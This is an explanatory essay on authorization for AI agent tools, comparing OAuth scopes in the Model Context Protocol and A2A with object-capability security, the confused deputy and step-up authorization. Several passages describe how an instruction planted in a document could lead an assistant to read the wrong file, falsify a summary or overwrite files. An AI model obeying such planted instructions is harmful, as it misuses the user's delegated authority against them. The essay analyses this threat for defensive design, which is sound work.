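# OAuth scopes in AI agent tool protocols compared with object capabilities

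## How an AI agent obtains access to a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. To read a file or send an email, it writes a structured request that names a function and supplies values for its parameters. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Developers call the function a tool and the request a tool call. Many tools belong to outside services that hold private data, such as a company's file store or a user's mailbox, so the service must check whether each tool call is authorized.

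The standard way to decide whether an agent may use a tool is OAuth, which comes from the web. OAuth lets a program act for a user at another service without learning the user's password. The user approves the access, and the program receives a credential called an access token, which it presents with each request. Security researchers have an older and stricter design, object-capability security, in which the reference that names a thing is also the permission to use it. In both designs, a program gets access by presenting something it holds. How similar they are beyond that depends on what an agent holds after going through OAuth and how it got it.

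### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). When the current version came out on 28 July 2026, the project's own announcement put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol is clearly in wide use, although downloads overstate the number of developers because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly.

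*Architecture* (2026), the overview in the Model Context Protocol specification, divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant. It connects to the model, keeps the full conversation and enforces the consent rules. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that communicates only with that server. A server offers tools and can be a small process on the user's machine or a service on the internet. Servers should receive only the context they need and not be able to see into one another.

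A client can request a server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and parameter schema. The model selects a tool based on this list and the user's prompt, and the client then sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a separate instruction from the user each time. The same page recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

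When an AI agent calls a tool, the model picks the tool and writes the arguments. The client, which is plain code, keeps the credentials and sends the message.

### One file out of 10,000

Suppose a company keeps 10,000 files on a document server that agents can access through MCP. An employee who is allowed to read all of them asks a desktop assistant to summarize one file, budget.xlsx, and mail the summary to one colleague. The document server offers a tool called `read_file`, which takes a file name. A second MCP server offers `send_mail`, which takes an address and the message text. The assistant has never contacted either server before.

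The whole job requires reading one file and sending one message to one address.

OAuth distinguishes four parties, and MCP adopts all four. The table matches them with the first half of the job.

| Party in OAuth | What it does | In MCP | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Decides whether to grant access | The user | The employee |
| Client | Requests access and uses it on the user's behalf | The MCP client | The assistant's client for the document server |
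| Authorization server | Asks for consent and issues access tokens | A separate service, or one hosted together with the MCP server | The company's login service |
| Resource server | Accepts access tokens and serves requests | The MCP server | The document server |

The authorization server is easy to confuse with the document server. The authorization server establishes who the user is and what the user granted, while the document server decides whether a token is valid for a given call and may still refuse the call under its own policy. The client is also easy to confuse with the user. Dissanayaka (2026), an identity architect who works through a similar file-store case in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, emphasizes that the token only lends the owner's authority and that an assistant does not come to own anything by fetching a document. In older uses of OAuth, the difference between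 client and user was hardly noticeable because the person who clicked "Approve" usually also operated the client afterwards.

### From a refused request to a token

The current rules are in *Authorization*, part of the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026. They produce the following sequence in the example.

1. The client sends the document server a request without a token. The server refuses it with the HTTP status code 401 ("Unauthorized") and, in a header of the reply, can give the address of a metadata document. The header should also list the scopes that the request needs, a scope being a text label for a kind of access, such as `files:read`.

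2. The client fetches the metadata document, in which the document server lists the authorization servers it works with. It picks one, the company's login service, and fetches that service's metadata too. This second document gives the addresses at which to ask for consent and to collect tokens. No one has to configure any of this by hand.

3. The client needs an identifier that the login service will accept. An administrator may have registered the client beforehand. If not, the recommended method is for the client to use a web address as its identifier, and the login service finds a description of the client at that address. This lets an assistant and a login service with no earlier relationship deal with each other, though the login service may still apply its own policy and turn the client away.

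4. The client opens the user's browser at the login service. The request it passes along contains the scopes and a `resource` parameter, which identifies the server that the token is for. The employee logs in and approves.

5. The login service redirects the browser back to the client with an authorization code, and should add its own identifier. The client compares any identifier it receives with the one it recorded before opening the browser and rejects the response if they differ. The check guards against a dishonest authorization server that tries to obtain a code or token issued by an honest one.

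6. The client sends the code to the login service and receives an access token in exchange. It may also receive a refresh token, with which it can get further access tokens later without sending the employee through the browser again.

7. The client repeats its original request, this time with the access token in a header. It has to include the token in every later HTTP request as well, and the document server has to check each time that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server.

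The code in the fifth step passes through the browser, where an attacker might intercept it. MCP therefore requires PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a secret, sends only a hash of it with the request for consent, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. An attacker who steals the code can't redeem it without the secret. If the login service's metadata doesn't indicate support for PKCE, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to stop the authorization process.

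With the token in hand, the client can call the tool. Shortened a little, the request for the budget file looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"file": "budget.xlsx"}}}
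```

The client supplied the line with the token, and the model supplied the file name. The word "Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it, which is one reason the specification advises authorization servers to issue short-lived tokens.

Before the assistant can send the summary, its other client has to go through the same sequence with the mail server and obtain a second token. The first token won't work there because a server must reject any token issued for a different server. If a call needs a scope that the client's token lacks, the server should return status 403 and list the missing scopes. The client can then ask the user to grant broader access.

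After step four, the employee is involved only in such requests for more access. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth captures consent once, when the person grants access, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later and in ways the person never imagined. This seems to me the largest practical difference between an agent and the programs OAuth was designed for.

An agent's requests depend on the text the model has read so far, including the contents of the files it opens, whereas a photo-printing service makes the requests its developers wrote into it.

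### Where the rules do not reach

MCP makes authorization optional, so a server that answers requests from anyone still conforms to the protocol. The authorization rules also cover only connections over HTTP. Many local servers instead use stdio, in which the host starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the standard input and output streams. These servers should not follow the OAuth procedure and should take their credentials from the environment, for example from a variable where the user has stored a key. If the document server ran this way, the employee would see no consent page from MCP, and the client would hold no MCP access token.

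Zhou and colleagues measured how often remote MCP servers use OAuth. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP handshake, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% relied on fixed tokens or API keys. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, which makes the 40.55% figure less alarming. However, one open server gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records of a company that had meant to keep the server internal.

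The team tested 119 of the OAuth servers end to end and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Testing at this scale required servers that let unknown clients register automatically, so the results may not apply to servers behind stricter corporate controls. They also predate the July 2026 rules. Still, they are a reason to judge what the OAuth specification achieves for agents separately from what deployed servers achieve. A comparison with object capabilities has to start from the specification, because a flawed design will not work better once it is deployed.

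### How the rules changed

The first release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The MCP changelog of March 2025 lists a new authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. According to the June 2025 changelog, the next revision classed MCP servers as resource servers and required clients to state which server a token is for. Parecki (2025) explained that, under this revision, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in. The November 2025 changelog lists a way to request more scopes during use and a recommendation to use web addresses as client identifiers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that, from July 2026, clients must check the authorization server's identifier when they receive one and must not reuse their registration credentials with a different authorization server. The same revision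 deprecated the older method of automatic client registration and removed sessions from the protocol, so each request must now be self-contained.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which agents use to hand work to one another, also relies on OAuth. Its current version appears to be 1.0, which MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed as the supported version on 2 November. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an A2A server publishes an "Agent Card" listing the authentication schemes it accepts, including OAuth, and the client obtains a token outside the protocol and sends it in an HTTP header. Each agent's developers decide what a token permits, because the A2A specification, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), leaves authorization logic "implementation-specific".

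### A token and a file name

At the end of the procedure, the assistant's client for the document server holds a token with the scope `files:read`. Its client for the mail server holds a separate token with a scope such as `mail:send`.

In MCP, a "capability" is a feature that a client or server supports, such as offering tools. In security theory, an object capability is an unforgeable reference that both designates one object and carries the authority to use it. MCP's documentation comes close to this second meaning in one place, which covers servers that keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket. Such a server can hand out an identifier for the basket, but the guidance for authenticated servers describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability", so the server should still check on every call whether the caller may use the basket.

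That answers the question for the basket's identifier, but it doesn't settle whether the access token that the agent's client now holds is a capability. An outsider cannot practically guess a well-made token, and a client that presents one gets its requests served, so the token meets much of the definition. But the name budget.xlsx is in another part of the request, among the arguments that the model wrote.

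## What makes a system an object-capability system

In the assistant's request for budget.xlsx, the file name identifies the file and the access token supplies the authority to access it. An object capability both identifies the file and supplies the authority, and no one can separate the two functions.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, as Levy recounts in *Early Capability Architectures* (1984). Their hypothetical operating system would run many people's programs at once and give each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not write it. To use the object, the program gives the capability's position in the list, so "3" means whatever its own third entry points to and means something else to another program. A number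 with no matching entry produces an error, and a program cannot use any number to reach an object outside its list.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a capability as a reference to anything except plain data. A reference provides access to an object, "indivisibly combining" the designation of the object, the permission to use it and the means of using it. The definition excludes data because permissions don't govern it. A program that can compute a number has that number, even if it is someone's secret key.

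The system must also ensure that objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold. A message can carry further references, which is how authority spreads. A program can therefore acquire a capability in only three ways. It can create the object, receive a reference from another program, or start with a reference its creator gave it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) calls these creation, transfer and endowment.

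File paths aren't capabilities, because a path is just a string and any program can write any string. C++ pointers aren't either, because a programmer can turn an integer into a pointer. Java's references are unforgeable, but Miller and Shapiro still exclude standard Java because its shared static variables let objects affect one another without holding references.

Two Unix commands that copy a file, both from Miller and Shapiro, make the difference concrete:

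```sh
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names as strings and opens the files itself, so it must run with the authority to open any file the user might name. When `cat` is used with redirection (`cat < source > destination`), the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. On a real Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it needs only those two files for this job. An object-capability system would remove the rest of that authority.

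### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) makes the best-known case for keeping designation and authority together. It tells a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Customers could run a compiler that Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language feature use in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let it write to this file, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained the billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

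A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it write, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else later gave the compiler the license.

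Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing whether to open a file with its own authority or the user's. This would have stopped the attack. But some applications soon needed to choose among more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it carried authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. With capabilities, the staff would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the user would give it a capability to the file for debugging output. The compiler would write statistics through one and debugging output through the other, without handling any file names. To overwrite the billing records, a user would have to give the compiler a capability to write them, which the user doesn't have.

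Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), simplify the story by giving the compiler permission to write BILL from the start. In Hardy's version, the compiler gets that permission unintentionally, through a license meant for STAT. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing records, but the user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. This is why Hardy notes that any other solution must protect STAT too. Narrowing a deputy's authority reduces the damage an attacker can do through it, but the deputy can still be confused into misusing the authority it retains.

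Capabilities don't prevent every confused-deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk built a small programming language and ran it under two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks each write against a policy. Under the capability rules, a program can't obtain a reference for writing to a location if the policy forbids it to write there. They count a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either has no influence on the final value or could have written that value directly.

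The capability rules stopped the compiler attack, in which the attacker supplies the target. They failed when the deputy already held the reference and the attacker influenced only what the deputy wrote, as when a web server passes hostile input to a database it is allowed to change. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop all such attacks if trusted code never starts with a reference to anything the attacker wants but cannot write, but they consider this restriction far too strong for practical programs. Tracking which parties have influenced each value stops the attacks that capabilities miss, but adds more runtime overhead.

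*Confused deputy*, a post on a capability discussion list, concedes much the same, that the guarantee covers only deputies that use object capabilities for all designation, and many ordinary deputies don't. For the assistant in the budget example, a capability that reaches only one colleague's mailbox would stop a planted instruction from sending the summary to a stranger, but not from falsifying it.

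### Four models of permission

Much of the confusion about capabilities comes from Butler Lampson's access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can hold authority) and a column for each resource. Each cell lists what the subject may do with the resource.

A system can store the access matrix by column, so that each file carries a list of the users who may read or write it, as with ordinary file permissions. Miller and colleagues call this model "ACLs as columns" (an ACL is an access control list). A system can also store the matrix by row, so that each subject carries a list of what it may use, which they call "capabilities as rows". The cells are the same either way, so many people concluded that access control lists and capabilities were equivalent.

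Miller and colleagues reject this conclusion for two reasons. First, the matrix is a snapshot that leaves out the rules for how its cells may change. Second, it doesn't show which way the references point. An entry in a file's access list points to a user, so a program needs another way to point to the file, usually a name, and anyone can write down a name. An entry in a subject's own list points to the resource, so it can both designate the resource and authorize its use. Rajani and colleagues later confirmed the difference formally by showing that, in their language, access control allows every step that capabilities allow and some others.

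In the "capabilities as keys" model, authority is like a key that nobody can forge but any holder can copy and give away. To use it, the holder must choose both a key and a door. A person can stand at a door without its key, or hold a key without knowing which door it opens.

In the remaining model, "object capabilities", a reference leads directly to an object, which may itself be a program that holds references. A program can pass a reference to another program only if it has a reference to the recipient. Miller and colleagues regard this as the true capability model because it describes nearly all the capability systems built.

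### Seven tests

To tell the models apart, Miller and colleagues define seven properties. The table puts each as a question, with an example.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Does indicating a resource always bring the authority to use it? | When the shell gives `cat` an open file, it also gives `cat` the ability to read it. |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Can subjects create new subjects as they run? | A program starts a helper that has only part of its own authority. |
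| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Does each subject manage the authorities it holds? | A program deletes an entry from its own capability list. |
| D. No ambient authority | Must a subject select which authority to use for an access? | Unix's `open()` fails, because the caller gives a file name and no credential. |
| E. Composability of authorities | Are resources also subjects? | What looks like a file is a program that forwards requests to the real file. |
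| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | Must X have access to Y before X can pass an authority to Y? | A program can hand a document to a printer only if it holds a reference to the printer. |
| G. Dynamic resource creation | Can new resources, with their own permissions, appear while the system runs? | A user creates a file and grants access to that file alone. |

Properties A and D affect whether a program can become a confused deputy. A implies D, because if a program can't point to a resource without presenting the authority to use it, every request involves a choice of authority. D alone is weaker but still useful. If the compiler has one key for the billing file and the user supplies another for the debugging file, a careful programmer can make the compiler use each key only for its own file. But a careless programmer might have the compiler try every key it holds until one works,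 which brings back the confused deputy problem.

Miller and colleagues say that properties B (dynamic subject creation) and G (dynamic resource creation) are necessary for least privilege, the principle that a program should have no more authority than its task requires, though neither is sufficient. Without B, a user can't start a program with less authority than the user has. Without G, the system can't express a permission for one particular file that someone has just created.

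Their verdicts on the four models and on three real mechanisms are as follows.

| Property | ACLs as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities | POSIX capabilities | SPKI certificates | Unix file descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Unspecified | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
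| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes | No | Possible but unusual | Yes, as pipes |
| F | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes | Yes, but by ACL | No | Yes, but by ACL |
| G | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An access-list system can't have Property A, because its references point from resources to subjects. The "no" entries for B and C in the access-list column are weaker claims, because they only describe the systems that Miller and colleagues knew in 2003. The matrix doesn't rule out an access-list system with either property.

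### Flags, certificates and open files

The three real mechanisms are useful for judging OAuth tokens, because each has some of the properties and lacks others.

POSIX capabilities divide the powers of a Unix administrator into flags, and each process has its own set. The flag CAP_CHOWN lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. No flag grants this power over a single file, and creating a file does not create a flag for it, so the mechanism lacks Property G. It also lacks Property D, because a process doesn't specify which flag it is relying on when it makes a request. The operating system kernel only checks whether the process has the required flag.

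Linux still uses a short list of broad permissions. Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* lists 41 flags, and the present design has room for 64. To keep the list manageable, it advises kernel developers to attach a new feature to an existing flag where possible and to avoid flags with a single use. As a result, CAP_SYS_ADMIN now covers so many operations that the manual calls it "the new root", after the all-powerful Unix account. Such a list is easy to administer, but it can't express permission to read only one file out of 10,000.

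SPKI, a public-key system from the 1990s, represents authority as a signed certificate that names a resource and a kind of access. Altering the name breaks the signature, so the authority always comes with a designation. SPKI still fails Property A, because the designation is readable text that anyone can write without having the authority. It passes Property D, since the holder has to choose and present a certificate. But SPKI has no secure way to tie a certificate to the message that explains its purpose, so a deputy that collects several certificates can still lose track of which one belongs to which request.

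Miller and colleagues conclude that SPKI lacks Property F because a holder may give a copy of a certificate to anyone. But according to *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999), a basic certificate grants authority to a cryptographic key, so a copy is useless to anyone without the matching private key. The certificate also has a yes-or-no setting for whether the holder may delegate. The working group considered using a number instead, to limit how many times authority could be passed on, but dropped the idea because nobody could predict the right limit. The group also knew that a holder without permission to delegate could lend out the private key or run a service that signs requests for others.

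The conclusion about F still holds, since a holder who may delegate can issue a certificate to any key. But the description of a key that anyone can copy and use fits an OAuth bearer token better than an SPKI certificate.

Unix file descriptors come closest to object capabilities. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a small number that identifies the open file within that process, much like a position in Dennis and Van Horn's list. Another process can't gain access by guessing the number. It has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from a process that has it. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, uses file descriptors to fix Hardy's compiler. A separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which writes its output to, say, descriptor 3.

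Miller and colleagues find two shortcomings in file descriptors. First, a file can't hold descriptors. A descriptor can lead through a pipe to a process that holds some, but a pipe doesn't support every file operation, such as jumping to an arbitrary position. Second, an access list controls the socket through which processes send descriptors to each other, so whether descriptors stay within a group of programs depends on the socket's permissions.

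The more serious problem is that Unix programs can bypass descriptors, and a system that allows this is not an object-capability system, however good its capability mechanism is. A process that holds only two descriptors can still call `open()` with any name and use the full authority of the user's account. Miller and Shapiro argue that object-capability systems differ from today's systems mainly by removing this other way to get access. Hardy had already warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

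### Confinement, revocation and the critics

Miller and colleagues argue that object-capability systems can keep authority from spreading and can take it back, and that old objections to the contrary are true of keys but not of object capabilities. Under Property F, a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to, so an untrusted program that starts with no outside references can't pass capabilities out. The KeyKOS operating system confined programs in practice. To make access revocable, a file's owner can hand out a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. Property E makes this method possible, and David Redell described it in 1974. After the owner turns the forwarder off, recipients and anyone they passed the capability to still hold it, but it no longer gives them access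 to the file. The confinement argument requires a system that can distinguish capabilities from data. In some systems, such as Amoeba, a capability is a string of bits, and a program can copy it anywhere it can write text unless the designers add further protection. Miller and Shapiro also leave out hidden channels, such as signals that one program sends another through the timing of its actions.

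Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, objected to the whole approach in a cryptography mailing list thread named after the 2003 paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*. Gutmann (2015) wrote that anyone can "demolish" all sorts of myths by picking examples very carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice, but he did not go into particulars. Leichter (2015) had made a similar charge the day before in a related thread, *Do capabilities work?*, and backed it with a case.

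Suppose only people who work in Area 51 may open a certain file. An access-list system can store that rule with the file and check it whenever someone tries to open the file. In a capability system, as Leichter sees it, someone would have to find everyone who qualifies, give each person a capability, and keep adding and removing capabilities as staff come and go. Leichter also complained that Miller and colleagues allowed capability systems clever additions without considering what similar additions could do for access lists.

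Frantz (2015), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered the complaint about additions by saying that the paper uses none and that people were building object-capability systems in the 1970s. Laurie (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, addressed the Area 51 case. A program called a powerbox can hold the capability to the file and decide at each request whether the person asking still qualifies. Laurie had no objection to the result looking like an access list, since the policy is one.

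Meijer (2015) replied most directly to Gutmann in *Capability Myths Demolished*, after about a decade of trying to use capabilities in real systems. Meijer granted that access lists can express rules that capabilities can't. But access lists can't enforce some of those rules either, such as "do not delegate", and Meijer had come to think that few useful policies were enforceable by access lists alone.

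Gutmann and Leichter's criticism of the choice of examples is fair. Miller and colleagues describe no task at which access lists do better, and they report no measurements. This weakens their claim that capabilities are the better design, but it doesn't affect the seven tests, which are equally useful to someone who prefers access lists.

In an earlier post in *Do capabilities work?* (2015), Gutmann also argued in favor of access lists. He said that users want rules such as "no one outside payroll and the employee concerned can see pay details", and that access lists suit most such rules better than capabilities do. He took the groups and permissions in Unix and Windows as evidence of what is practical. Another participant replied that access lists succeeded because capabilities are extremely hard to add to a system that already relies on ambient authority. If so, the popularity of access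 lists is weak evidence of their merits. The payroll rule is a stronger argument, because even with a powerbox, some component has to look up who works in payroll before it lets anyone see the file.

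## What a scope names and what it leaves out

The assistant in the budget example holds an OAuth token with the scope `files:read`. Whether the token is more precise than a POSIX capability flag such as CAP_CHOWN depends on what a scope can express and who chooses the token's scopes.

### A label for a kind of access

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the scope value as a list of space-separated, case-sensitive strings. Whoever runs the authorization server defines the strings. Their order doesn't matter, and each one adds a further range of access. The standard gives no string a meaning, so the colon in `files:read` is only a character a developer chose. A server that receives a token must check that the token's scope covers the requested resource, but the standard doesn't specify how.

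The lists of scopes that companies publish for MCP servers can be very short. Sample code from Cloudflare sets up an authorization server that can grant `mcp:read`, `mcp:write` and `offline_access`, which a client uses to request a refresh token. The software company ActiveViam documents an MCP server with `mcp.read` and `mcp.write`. GitHub has a longer list, but one scope can cover a great deal. *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes `repo` as full access to public, internal and private repositories, including reading and writing code.

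A scope such as `files:read` covers a whole class of resources. A token with that scope permits reading files, but nothing in it identifies a particular file, such as budget.xlsx.

A system passes Property G, one of the seven tests from Miller and colleagues, if new resources can appear with their own permissions while it runs. If the employee creates layoffs.docx tomorrow, the token the assistant obtained today will already cover it, and the employee will have no chance to exclude it. The employee also cannot issue a token for layoffs.docx alone, because the vocabulary has no string for it. A fixed scope vocabulary therefore fails Property G for the same reason that POSIX capability flags do.

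The document server may also keep an access list for each file, and access lists do have Property G. But such a list usually records what the employee may open. If the employee may open layoffs.docx, the assistant can open it too, because its token gives it the employee's authority. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists as a common mistake treating the scopes in a token as sufficient without authorization logic on the server. A server that checks the employee's permissions avoids this mistake and protects files the employee can't open, but it still doesn't limit the assistant to one file.

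### A scope for every file

A scope can name a single resource, though, because OAuth doesn't fix the set of scopes. Kernel developers decide which flags Linux has, but the operators of an authorization server can define as many scope strings as they like, including `files:read:budget.xlsx`. Some services already name resources this way. In the protocol Docker uses for its image registries, a scope such as `repository:samalba/my-app:push` allows uploads to one repository.

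The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also let a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of a particular request, without having to list them in advance. The document server could answer a call for budget.xlsx with status 403 and the scope `files:read:budget.xlsx`. The client would then open the browser, and the employee would see a request for that one file. A file created tomorrow would need a new scope string, which today's token lacks. Scopes used this way satisfy Property G, so the failure comes from the vocabularies developers choose, not from OAuth's scope parameter.

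Still, giving each file its own scope creates problems, some of which come from the format. Hardt's syntax excludes spaces, double quotes, backslashes and non-ASCII characters, so a file name like "Q3 budget.xlsx" would have to be encoded. Hardt also advises against putting sensitive information in scopes as plain text, since they may travel over insecure channels, and a name like layoffs.docx is sensitive. The document server could use random identifiers instead, but the login service would then have to get the matching file names from the document server to show the employee a readable consent page. Rich Authorization Requests, a later OAuth extension, replaces the flat string with structured data, but both clients and servers have to support it.

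Interruptions are a larger problem. If the employee asks for a summary of 50 files and `read_file` opens one file per call, the employee may see 50 consent pages. Under MCP, servers should put all the scopes for one operation into one challenge, but this doesn't help when each file is a separate operation.

Giving each file its own scope can also make the request too long. `files:read:budget.xlsx` has 22 characters, so a list of 10,000 scopes of that length would take about 230,000 characters, including separators. The client normally sends its scopes in a URL, and ordinary web servers reject URLs far shorter than that.

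This matters mostly for jobs that touch many files. For a summary of one budget, the employee would see one consent page that mentions one file, which seems worthwhile.

### Who decides what to ask for

An MCP client usually takes its scopes from the server it wants to use. It must treat the scopes listed in the server's first refusal as authoritative for the operation. If the refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope listed in `scopes_supported`, a field in the server's metadata document. If that field is missing too, the client sends no scope. Hardt's OAuth 2.0 specification then requires the authorization server to apply a default or reject the request.

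Model Context Protocol (MCP) justifies requesting every scope on the grounds that its clients are general-purpose programs, which rarely have enough information about a particular service to choose among its scopes. If the client requests them all, the authorization server and the user can decide which to grant. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) attributes this lack of information partly to MCP having no standard place in a tool's description to state the scopes the tool needs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on how to identify and authorize agents, reports the same gap in OAuth as a whole, which lacks any mapping between scopes and what an agent can do.

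The argument works only if the user can choose. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez report in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* that until Cloudflare changed its consent page in August 2026, users had to approve an application's whole request or deny it. An employee who needs the application that day will probably approve the whole request.

In practice, much depends on which scopes the server's developers list in `scopes_supported`. According to the specification, the field is meant to hold the minimal set needed for basic use, and publishing every possible scope is a common mistake. A well-chosen list can narrow a grant considerably. Sumo Logic's *MCP Server Publishes Supported OAuth Scopes* (2026) announced on 10 August that the company's server now published such a list, so that clients would request only the scopes relevant to MCP instead of every scope available in the customer's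 organization. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has used these lists since March 2026, when jgershen-oai's change *use scopes_supported for OAuth when present on MCP servers* (2026) made it request the advertised scopes unless others had been configured.

Some servers require a token to have every scope on the list. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* explains that a compliant client will request exactly the scopes on the list, and that by default the server accepts only tokens that have all of them. If a user managed to decline one scope, the server would reject the resulting token. MCP's security guidance instead recommends that servers accept tokens with reduced scopes.

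When a client tries something its token doesn't cover, the server chooses which additional scopes to ask for. According to the guidance, it can list only the scopes for the refused operation, add related scopes that are commonly used with them, or also add scopes it expects the client to need soon. The guidance recommends the second option, to spare users repeated prompts. The same page lists "bundling unrelated privileges to preempt future prompts" as a mistake, which differs from the third option only in specifying that the privileges are unrelated.

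Curity's *MCP Authorization Isn’t Enough For AI Agents* criticizes this arrangement because the MCP server, not the user, decides which operations count as sensitive. Whether a call is sensitive can depend on its arguments, and a user connecting to someone else's server can't add rules about those arguments. Curity has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a competing approach, in which a central policy service decides on each action. Its description of MCP is accurate, but OAuth lets an authorization server follow the resource owner's instructions to grant less than the client asked for, so the user's lack of control also comes from how companies build their consent pages.

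### What one save adds

Suppose the employee reads the summary and asks the assistant to correct one figure in budget.xlsx. The document server has a `write_file` tool that requires the scope `files:write`, and the client's token has only `files:read`. The server answers with status 403 and this header:

```http
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
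```

The client now begins what MCP calls step-up authorization. It adds the scopes in the challenge to the ones it requested before and sends the employee back to the login service with the combined list. The employee approves, the client receives a new token for `files:read files:write`, and the assistant saves the file.

The table tracks the client's access, assuming the employee is allowed to edit every file on the server and the client keeps renewing its token.

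| Moment | Scopes in the token | Files it can read | Files it can change | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first consent | `files:read` | 10,000 | 0 | Read one file |
| After the step-up | `files:read files:write` | 10,000 | 10,000 | Read and change one file |
| A week and 200 new files later | `files:read files:write` | 10,200 | 10,200 | Nothing |

After the step-up, the token permits 20,000 combinations of a file and an action (reading or changing), and the job needs two of them. An instruction planted in a document could already lead the assistant to read the wrong file, and after the step-up it could also lead the assistant to overwrite any file on the server.

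The rule that clients combine old and new scopes came out of a practical failure. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes building an MCP server at the software company WunderGraph in which each tool required its own scopes. A test client connected with `employees:read` and listed employees. It then tried to update an employee's mood, which required `employees:write`. The server's challenge listed only that scope, as an older OAuth standard recommends, and the official developer kit replaced the client's old scope with the new one. The new token could write but not read, so the next read failed. The client then asked for `employees:read` and lost `employees:write`, and the cycle repeated endlessly, with the browser opening for consent each time.

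The MCP specification of the time relied on servers to prevent this by including the client's existing scopes in the challenge. Soormally objected that a server would then have to track what each client had received, and that the challenge would no longer describe the operation. Soormally thought the server should list the scopes the operation needs and the client should accumulate them. The July 2026 specification has that rule.

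The specification recommends one token with the union of scopes. This is a sensible fix and stops the loop, but it also means that the token's scopes normally grow during a session. A client could, in principle, keep separate tokens for reading and writing and present whichever one the call required, so that reading a file would never put write access at risk.

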